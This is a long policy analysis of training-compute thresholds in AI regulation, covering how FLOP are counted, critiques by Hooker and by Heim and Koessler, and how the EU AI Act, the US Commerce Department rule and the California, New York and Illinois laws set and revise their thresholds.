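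The Forum also excludes recomputation, in which a developer recalculates intermediate results instead of storing them. This saves memory but adds nothing to the model's abilities. The formula omits these operations, while a count based on chip-hours includes them unless someone subtracts them.

Training compute is harder to count when models are combined. If a developer trains three models with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each, then merges them and trains the result further, the Forum treats them as one model with at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer only runs them side by side, like a chatbot and a separate safety filter, they remain three models, each below the threshold. A developer can also average the parameters of separately trained models without further training. Under the Forum's principle, it seems that the compute of those models would not be added together. However, Hooker (2024) points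 out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that combinations tend to outperform single models, so counting only one could understate the risk.

Distillation may be the largest gap in training-compute thresholds. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability with far less compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. Current policies typically count only the compute used to train the student, and omit what was used to train the teacher and generate its outputs.

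Counting the teacher's compute in full would also cause problems. If the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the student 3 × 10^24, the student's recorded total would exceed 5.3 × 10^25. Every other model distilled from that teacher would also have the teacher's compute added to its total, including models too weak to raise concern. A company that trains on another company's outputs may not even know the teacher's total. Reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, raise a similar question because they take compute to build and the rules mostly don't count it.

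Most of the Forum's exclusions would lower the compute figure that its own members have to report, though some are technically sound, most clearly the exclusion of recomputation. The disputes over fine-tuning and synthetic data matter mainly for models whose compute is within a small factor of the threshold, while distillation can give a model abilities that would otherwise require ten or more times its recorded compute.

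### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best trigger available because of when and how people can measure it. More compute goes with lower loss (a model's average prediction error), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with more risk. Each of these links is imperfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, and has to do so anyway to book the chips. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions during training, such as security against theft. A test of the finished model would come too late to trigger these. The calculation also takes little effort, and developers can't easily avoid the threshold by training less, because with the same methods less training yields a weaker model. A cloud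 company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or design.

Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, excluding staff and experiments. These estimates rest on a rather optimistic assumption about chip rental prices. A compute threshold therefore places the regulatory burden on developers that can afford it.

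*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes compute as something that governments can detect, measure and withhold, and that depends on a very concentrated supply chain. It also predicts that progress in hardware and software will erode the leverage this gives governments over time.

Cloud companies cannot confirm the compute figures of some of the largest developers, because those developers run their own data centres. A regulator would need records from inside the developer, though it could at least compare them with the number of chips the developer owns.

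Heim and Koessler conclude that the more precise a metric is, the heavier the duties it should trigger, with crude metrics triggering only light ones. Crossing a compute threshold should lead to a notification, model evaluations and a risk assessment, and the results should determine most of the safeguards. If a regulator requires precautions immediately, a developer should be able to drop them once it shows they are unnecessary. Environmental regulators in the United States similarly check first whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carry out a fuller risk assessment only if it does.

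### Hooker's case against it

Hooker thinks the link between compute and capability is too unstable for compute to trigger even a light duty. She compares models on a public leaderboard, where Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters easily beat Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23, also with 8 billion, easily beat BLOOM with 176 billion. Over two years, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77%.

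These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare models by number of parameters, while the legal thresholds are set in operations. By the formula above, a model with 8 billion parameters uses as much compute as one with 180 billion if it trains on 22.5 times as many tokens. Some of the small models that beat large ones had simply trained for longer. But the improvement over two years is too large to dismiss, and Hooker gives good reasons for it.

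Developers get more capability from each operation when they remove duplicates and poor material from the training data. They also improve models in ways that add little or no training compute, such as by letting them reason step by step, search documents or use tools. Hooker, like Heim and Koessler, cites estimates that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A new architecture can overturn the relationship between compute and capability altogether. A count of operations also does not reflect safety work, so two models with the same total fall into the same class even if only one has had safety training.

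Hooker's other main objection is that to justify a particular threshold, a regulator would need to predict which abilities appear around it. Scaling laws, which researchers often fit to fewer than 100 models, have held up mainly for predicting loss and are much worse at predicting specific abilities. Code generation has improved fairly predictably with compute, but many other abilities have not. Hooker finds no explanation in any policy for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number.

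The 2023 executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six but did not appear markedly riskier than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data under half of the training data.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what compute thresholds are for. If crossing a threshold leads only to closer examination, the developer of a harmless model that crosses it has to do some tests and paperwork. They also doubt that later enhancements will let a model overtake others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute, since large models benefit from the same enhancements, sometimes more. A cautious regulator could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for such improvements.

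This works well for harmless models above the threshold but much less well for dangerous ones below it, because they don't get the closer review that is meant to make up for the filter's crudeness. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) offers a possible example in ESM3, a biological model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. It argues that the European Commission could designate the model anyway, because the AI Act allows designation on other grounds. That route is valuable, but only if someone notices the model. Heim and Koessler themselves are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology, where specialised tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models and data quality matters more.

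### Compute spent on answering

Both papers date from 2024, just as developers were learning to improve models by using more inference, which means running the trained model for longer on each answer. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, o1-high scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 48%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the scores were 95% and 50%. The additional training probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Epoch judges that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

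*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that a model trained below a compute threshold might match models above it if someone uses enough compute for inference. Giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute would probably waste most of it, because performance levels off, though developers were quickly finding ways to push that point back. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that repeated sampling and longer reasoning could let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training.

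Adding inference to the total would not solve the problem, because a single answer uses very little compute compared with training. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. If the model with 100 billion parameters reasons for a million tokens about one question, it uses about 2 × 10^17 operations, and it would take 45 million such answers to equal its pre-training. Even if that reasoning made the difference between failing and solving a dangerous task, it would barely change the total. Adding up everyone's use would produce a large number, but it would mostly measure the model's popularity, and nobody would know it before release.

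According to *Beyond Training*, every existing regime still uses only training compute to trigger its duties, and none attaches a duty to inference. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) concludes that one would have to stretch the AI Act's phrase about cumulative compute used for training "quite far" to cover the real source of a reasoning model's abilities.

### A better model from less compute

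Defenders of compute thresholds have often cited the historical record. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* acknowledges that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but argues that the frontier language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute".

GPT-5 probably broke that pattern in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than its immediate predecessor, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. OpenAI has not published the figures. Epoch attributes the drop to reasoning techniques, which let a developer cut pre-training by roughly a factor of ten and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training gives the same performance as spending $200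 million and $2 million. OpenAI was short of time and could not yet apply the new methods at the scale of GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller model.

Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute of the largest runs grew fivefold a year. GPT-5 was therefore not a complete outlier. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat their best rivals.

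Compute has failed as a way to rank models, since a regulator that inspected only the model with the most compute would have examined the wrong one. It can still work as a filter, which only needs to catch the leading models, because GPT-5 can use less compute than GPT-4.5 and still be above 10^25. The tenfold saving is also compatible with Heim and Koessler's prediction that enhancements would not make up for orders of magnitude of pre-training. But the saving is as large as the whole safety margin they suggested, and it took about a year to appear.

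Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary. Expanding post-training added little compute while it was a tiny share of the total, but once it becomes a large share, tripling it nearly triples the total. GPT-6 would therefore probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. If so, training compute would regain some of its value as an indicator of which models are at the frontier, provided the count includes post-training.

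### What efficiency does to a fixed line

Even without reasoning models, developers would need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, because they keep finding better architectures and training methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates ranging from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction per year, from works published between 2024 and 2026. If a model needs 10^25 FLOP today, the compute needed to match it later falls as follows:

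| Yearly efficiency gain | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6x | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 16x | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 60x | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a threshold fixed at 10^25 FLOP will after two years be nine times too high to catch models as capable as those it first caught, or 36 times too high if the yearly factor is 6. The lowest and highest estimates of this decline differ by a factor of 400 after two years, so a regulator could not write a fixed schedule of reductions into law without later revising it.

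The figure in the bottom row also matters for enforcement. On the same assumptions as before, a run of 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP would occupy fewer than 40 A100 chips for a week, and no regulator could realistically monitor every cluster of that size. *The Closing Window* warns that if efficiency kept improving, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible at some point, for example once a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

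Efficiency gains don't necessarily mean that the compute threshold should always move down. According to Heim and Koessler, lowering it keeps it at the same level of capability but brings in more and more small developers, while raising it spares them but lets more capable models go unexamined. Cheaper hardware and larger budgets also push more models over a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that this trend will accelerate through 2028. Because society may also get better at withstanding what a given model can do, Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast the threshold needs to fall.

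Much of the disagreement is about which models a compute threshold should identify. Some people want early notice of abilities that no model has had before. Efficiency gains matter little for this purpose, because the leading developers adopt the better methods too and usually also use more compute, so the threshold can rise with the frontier. Others worry about a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, which stays dangerous after the frontier has moved on. As training becomes more efficient, models with that ability can fall below a fixed threshold, and they fall below a rising one sooner.

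### Proposals to repair or replace the metric

Hooker would replace the fixed number with a percentile. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, possibly including compute, and examine the top 5 to 10%. The European Union similarly sets its poverty line at 60% of median income, so that it rises with incomes. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from Cohere, the AI developer whose research lab she led, also recommends dynamic thresholds and clearer rules for counting compute.

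A percentile threshold adjusts automatically, but a developer would not know before training whether its model would end up in the top tenth, because that depends on what everyone else releases. The approach would guarantee scrutiny for a share of models each year, although Hooker says it would guarantee a number. Five percent of 200 models is 10, but 5% of 2,000 is 100. Anyone could also dilute the ranking by releasing many trivial models.

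Another candidate is effective compute, which adjusts the raw total for better methods. If a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and its methods are three times as efficient as those of a reference model, the effective total is 1.5 × 10^25. This would address the problem shown in the table above. But Heim and Koessler advise against using it in regulation, because researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to use, and outsiders would need confidential details to check the result. They think it is better suited to companies' internal policies.

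*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* tentatively suggests two thresholds. One would cover any model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training. The other, perhaps at 10^24, would cover only models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. This targets the relevant feature and keeps the trigger fairly easy to check. But reasoning training is now routine, so the condition on the lower threshold excludes few serious models, and the proposal may amount in practice to a single threshold at 10^24. Distilled models could still fall below it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models among the ways developers can reach comparable capabilities while remaining below a threshold.

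Epoch AI and its co-authors from Google DeepMind doubt that updating the compute threshold will be enough, because nobody understands well how different uses of compute combine to produce capabilities. They suggest better research on the metric, a stronger evaluation system alongside it, or a shift towards regulating applications or whole organisations. An organisation-level rule would avoid most of the accounting disputes, since it would not matter which model an operation belonged to. Google DeepMind would be subject to the rules whether they applied to models or to organisations.

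Erben and colleagues would keep a compute threshold but use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, rather than to track a fixed level of capability. Including that many models makes some allowance for those like GPT-5, which may lead in capability without leading in compute. Developers would notify the authorities when they commit the resources for pre-training, and regulators and expert groups would review the threshold regularly.

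## How the European Union set its compute threshold and whether to raise it

The European Union's compute threshold is in Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which defines a class of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Their providers, the companies that develop them and put them on the market, have to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. A model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. When the rules took effect in August 2025, the Commission had not yet specified how to test for such capabilities, so classification depended mainly on training compute.

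### From a number to a duty

The law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if it is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers book their chips well in advance, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask them to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run begins.

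A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. For example, a provider that plans to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP when the leading models use twenty times as much can submit benchmark forecasts and design details to show that its model will lag well behind them. The provider has to supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties end, though the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. Good safeguards are not grounds for an exemption, because the Commission considers that a well-guarded model still poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep assessing and reducing.

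The Commission can also put a model below 10^25 into the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, based on criteria listed in an annex, such as the number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

This power to designate models matters because, until the Commission adds other triggers, a provider's duty to notify depends only on compute. According to the guidelines, however, a model belongs to the class from the moment it has high-impact capabilities, however little compute it took. A developer that matched the leading models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be subject to all the other duties without having to notify the Commission.

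The Commission can change the figure itself without new legislation by adopting a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers the law gives it. Under Article 51, it must amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The Commission judges when a change is necessary.

### Where 10^25 came from

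The EU's compute threshold dates from 2023 and appeared in a draft of the clause, the EU AI Act's *Article 52a*, before the law was final. Neither the draft nor the final clause explains the number, which was one of Hooker's complaints.

The EU most likely based the threshold of 10^25 FLOP on the models available at the time. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The nearest power of ten below that is 10^25. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10^25, was also above the threshold, while Inflection AI's Inflection-2 was almost exactly on it. If so, the threshold marks where the frontier was in 2023, and setting it did not require working out how much compute makes a model dangerous.

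### The consultation of spring 2025

The Act set a compute threshold for systemic risk but none for classifying a model as general-purpose. That classification affects many more companies, because every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy. On 22 April 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on guidelines to settle which models qualify. Although the Commission called the consultation "targeted", its *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025) invited all interested stakeholders, from model providers to civil society and academia, to respond by 22 May.

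The AI Office is the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* proposed to presume that a model is general-purpose if it can generate text or images and took more than 10^22 FLOP to train. The AI Office called compute "an imperfect proxy" but thought benchmarks were too immature to use instead, and it wanted a test that small firms could easily apply.

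The AI Office derived its threshold of 10^22 FLOP from a recital of the AI Act, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on "a large amount of data", should count as sufficiently general. Because the recital doesn't define "a large amount", the office compared the training compute of four models, three with about a billion parameters and one with 3.8 billion. The figures ranged from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a factor of 40, so 10^22 was one of several defensible choices.

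The draft also covered companies that modify someone else's model. A company would become a provider if its modification used more compute than a third of the relevant threshold. That was roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the general duties (a third of 10^22) and roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the systemic-risk duties (a third of 10^25). The AI Office reasoned that the original provider could not be expected to have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks. It assumed that few or no modifications were yet that large. A second condition applied the systemic-risk duties to a company whose modification brought a smaller model's total compute above 10^25 FLOP. If one company trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another added 2.5 × 10^24, the second company would owe those duties.

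The survey asked whether compute was currently the best metric, whether 10^22 was a reasonable threshold, how many models and companies it would cover, and which modifications above 3 × 10^21 should be exempt. AFME's *Consultation Response* (2025) reproduces eight of the questions. None concerns the 10^25 threshold, which guidelines could not have changed.

AFME, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, speaks for banks and other firms that mostly adapt models built by others. It said compute was not the best metric for generality because hardware and software change too quickly, and suggested also considering how many kinds of input a model takes and the range of tasks it performs. Yet it accepted 10^22 as reasonable and agreed that compute was the best metric for the size of a modification. It did not estimate how many models would be covered. Its main concern was that a bank might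 become a provider by fine-tuning a model for its own work. It wanted a bank to count as a provider only if the fine-tuning significantly expanded what the model could do.

AFME also objected that many model providers don't disclose their training compute, so a company that modifies a model has to rely on what the provider tells it. This objection applies well beyond banking.

Wouter Seinen, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*, also thought it unclear how the Commission would audit a developer's compute, or how the total shows a model's importance or risk. He complained that the approach was not "technology neutral" and that counting FLOP would make little sense for models trained on quantum computers. The audit problem was more urgent than the quantum one. His colleague Nils Rauer still welcomed the guidance, because companies needed some initial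 direction and no court had yet ruled on the Act.

### What changed in the final guidelines

The Commission published the final guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the rules took effect. It had also taken advice from member states and from a pool of experts at its research service. The main changes were these:

| Point | Draft, April 2025 | Final, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for a general-purpose model | more than 10^22 FLOP | more than 10^23 FLOP |
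| What the model must generate | text or images | language (as text or audio), or images or video from text |
| Force of this test | rebuttable presumption | "indicative criterion" |
| A provider's further training of its own model | a new model if it exceeds a third of the relevant threshold | always the same model |
| Another company's modification | counts above a third of the relevant threshold | counts above a third of the original model's training compute |
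| Estimate due before pre-training | pre-training compute | all training compute |
| Tolerance in the estimate | approximations that change the result by less than 5% | 30% |
| Procedure for contesting systemic risk | none | set out in detail |

The tenfold rise in the first row came from a change of sample. The European Commission was still looking for a typical billion-parameter model, but now among commercial models. It explains in a footnote that several of its earlier examples below 10^23 FLOP were research models trained by academics and non-profits, which it now considered unrepresentative. Three of the draft's four examples were below that level. By the usual formula, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion training tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion. The higher threshold still covers many models. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will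 exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the number of models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP at 324 or more.

The test also became less rigid. A model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it can only do a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, and a model below it can qualify in exceptional cases. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

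The draft set the one-third rule at a third of a fixed threshold. The final rule sets it at a third of the compute that went into the original model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *EU Commission* (2025), overlooks this change and describes the rule in both as a third of the original model's compute.

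For large models, the final rule sets a much higher threshold than the draft did. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Under the draft, a company that used more than 3 × 10^21 FLOP to modify it and put the result on the market would have taken on the general duties, and above 3 × 10^24 FLOP the systemic-risk duties as well. Under the final rule, it takes on neither until it has used almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the Act's own threshold for systemic risk. This gives AFME's members most of what they wanted on fine-tuning. The larger the original model, the more compute a company can now use to modify it without taking on these duties, although the AI Office had argued in April that a modification of 3 × 10^24 FLOP could significantly change the risks.

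The final rule also depends on the original model's total training compute, which, as AFME had pointed out, many providers do not disclose. The overview lists a third of 10^23 and a third of 10^25 FLOP alongside the rule, and these would make sense as substitutes when a company doesn't know the original total.

The Commission's new approach to estimating compute partly accounts for changes in training. The draft asked for an advance estimate of pre-training compute only, on the assumption that pre-training made up the vast majority of the total. Reasoning training was already making that assumption doubtful, and the final text asks for the total. Orrick reports that estimates have a 30% tolerance, which makes the threshold less exact. A model that took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train could have an acceptable estimate of 8.4 × 10^24 and appear to be below the threshold.

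### The dispute over 10^25

In a document dated 20 January 2025, before the consultation opened, France urged the Commission to update the threshold and the other criteria for systemic risk by 2 August. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported the request for the regulatory news service MLex in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. It was part of a wider French submission on simplifying EU rules, which also called for a pause in new legislation and more support for European AI start-ups.

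Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that by July Germany had joined France in pressing for a higher threshold, and that both governments wanted to ease the burden on local firms. France's interest is clear from Epoch AI's estimates, which put two models from the French developer Mistral AI just above the current threshold, Mistral Large (1.1 × 10^25 FLOP) and Mistral Large 2 (2.1 × 10^25 FLOP).

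Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold, combined with a way for providers to rebut the classification. Bengio is known for his warnings about advanced AI, so support for changing the number extended beyond people who wanted less regulation. The Act already allows providers to contest their classification, and the guidelines had just set out how, so the experts presumably wanted something broader or easier to use. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its effort to simplify the EU's digital rules.

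An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, below the procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. The same note listed the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a legal news summary of another MLex report. It was unclear whether the criteria could still appear in 2026. In April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

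The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with the threshold still at 10^25. They include fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had amended the AI Act in July, but Article 51 still gave that figure in early September, and no delegated act appears to have changed it since.

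### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train by mid-2025, and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For many of the others it inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models with known training compute. Nine of the models with a numerical estimate were below 2 × 10^25, so an error of that size could mean they were actually under the threshold. Outside counts like this one are therefore approximate, and the Commission needs figures from the providers themselves.

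Only two models on the list had an estimate above 10^26. xAI's Grok-3 was estimated at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though Epoch AI called the Claude figure speculative.

These counts go out of date quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For the same dates, it expects about 10 and 61 if investment levels off, and about 80 and 528 if investment booms. Epoch AI counts a model and its later post-trained versions as one model, much as the final guidelines do when the same provider makes those versions.

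### Raising, keeping or replacing the number

The wording of the Act favours a higher number. High-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, and the Commission states in its guidelines that this level is not fixed. Grok-3's training compute was already 46 times the threshold in February 2025. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP a year later was unlikely to be among the most advanced unless its developer had been unusually efficient.

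False alarms also burden providers more under the AI Act than they would under the light duties that Heim and Koessler had in mind. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must meet all the systemic-risk duties at once, and they still apply while it contests them.

The Commission must also consider its own workload. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin. At that staffing level, the forecast for 2028 would mean three to nine models per person, though many of the models would be obsolete by then. Providers can contest individually, but each case requires a reasoned decision, and a single delegated act could spare the Commission dozens of these decisions.

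The best argument for keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP is that models trained with that much compute become more capable every year. Even if efficiency improves only threefold a year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 can do what would have taken 27 times as much compute in 2023. Anyone who worried about GPT-4 in 2023 has more reason to worry about the 2026 model. But the Act's definition is relative to the most advanced models, so a model far enough behind them falls outside it, however dangerous it is. People who want to keep the threshold for this reason therefore disagree with the definition itself.

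Legal predictability is a weaker argument for keeping the current threshold. Raising it would impose no new duties, and the Act has always stated that the figure could change. Companies would lose some of what they had spent on compliance, but that harm is modest.

But a single increase would soon be outdated. Epoch AI assumes that the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about 18 months. It projects 30 models above 10^26 at the start of 2027, about as many as it found above 10^25 in mid-2025. The update France requested would have to be repeated every year or two.

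A regulator could instead set the threshold to catch the 10 to 20 most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues proposed. On Epoch AI's list, a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have done this in mid-2025. Eleven models had compute estimates above it, and eight more had no numerical estimate, so the total would have been between 11 and 19. Both Mistral models would have been below the threshold. A regulator would have to recalculate the threshold regularly, with better data than Epoch AI had.

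Article 51 also expressly allows the Commission to add benchmarks or other measures of capability. Removing compute would probably need new legislation, because the article only lets the Commission amend the thresholds and supplement the indicators. In April 2025 the AI Office thought benchmarks were too immature even for deciding which models are general-purpose, and the final guidelines say only that the Commission may take benchmarks into account in future.

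Raising the threshold without adding such a measure would be risky. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and that training GPT-5 took less. If both estimates are right, GPT-5, the leading model of August 2025, would have fallen below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and OpenAI would not have had to notify the Commission of it.

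## Company size, user numbers and open weights as further criteria

A compute threshold covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones, and lawmakers have added criteria to correct both errors. The effect depends on whether the law joins the criteria with "and" or "or". A law that covers a model only if it took 10^26 operations to train *and* its developer earns half a billion dollars a year exempts small companies, along with any dangerous models they build. Covering models that took 10^25 operations *or* reach 10,000 businesses brings in some that fall below the compute threshold, including harmless ones. American states and South Korea have mostly joined their criteria with "and". The EU AI Act has a list joined with "or", which only the European Commission can invoke.

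### The 2023 order and the Commerce Department's rule

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. Companies could hardly tell before training whether a model would qualify, so the order also set interim thresholds of 10^26 operations in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, to apply until the department set its own.

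The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. The first trigger for reporting was a training run of more than 10^26 operations, under way or planned within six months. The second was a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second and fast connections between its machines. About 100,000 chips performing 10^15 operations a second each would reach that peak, and at full speed they would complete 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Through the second trigger, the government would have learned who could train such a model, even if they had no plans to.

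A company that met either trigger would have had to notify the bureau every quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. The questions would have covered security, ownership of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests. The draft did not require safeguards or a delay in release, which roughly fits Heim and Koessler's recommendation that a crude metric trigger only light obligations. The bureau expected the rule to cover zero to 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year.

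The rule's wording was less precise than its figures. The bureau's explanation applied the first trigger to dual-use foundation models, but the rule covered "any AI model training run", which would include training a very large weather model. The rule also counted operations per run, without specifying whether to add together successive runs on the same model.

The bureau invited comments on the thresholds, the reporting schedule and the storage of sensitive data until 11 October 2024. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Critics of the executive order also disputed its legal basis, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president secure supplies for national defence. The bureau answered that the defence industry would come to depend on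 these models, so the government needed to know whether they were safe and reliable.

On 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finalised the rule, President Trump rescinded the order that required it. The 10^26 figure remained in use in state law and in South Korea.

### Cost and revenue tests in the states

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, set thresholds for both compute and cost. It covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered modified versions of those models if the modification used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the $100 million minimum.

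A fixed cost test becomes looser as computing gets cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26. If prices halve, it buys 2.9 × 10^26, and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would no longer be covered by the law. Better training methods also make that model more capable than earlier models of the same size. Loosening over time is odd for a safety threshold, though it keeps the law focused on developers with money.

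Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the 10^26 figure but replaced the cost test with a revenue test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer", and one with annual gross revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer". Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a conglomerate can't avoid the heavier duties of a large frontier developer by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

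New York adopted the same test in 2026. Its RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, at first defined a large developer by its spending on computing. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* describes a threshold of more than $100 million in total spent on training frontier models, with an exemption for academic research at accredited universities. It says the act also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, whereas Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) treats the $5 million as a minimum for any single frontier model. The 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. New York had been the only one of these states to address distillation expressly, and the revenue test does not cover it.

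Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A large frontier developer is again one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' threshold definitions "materially identical".

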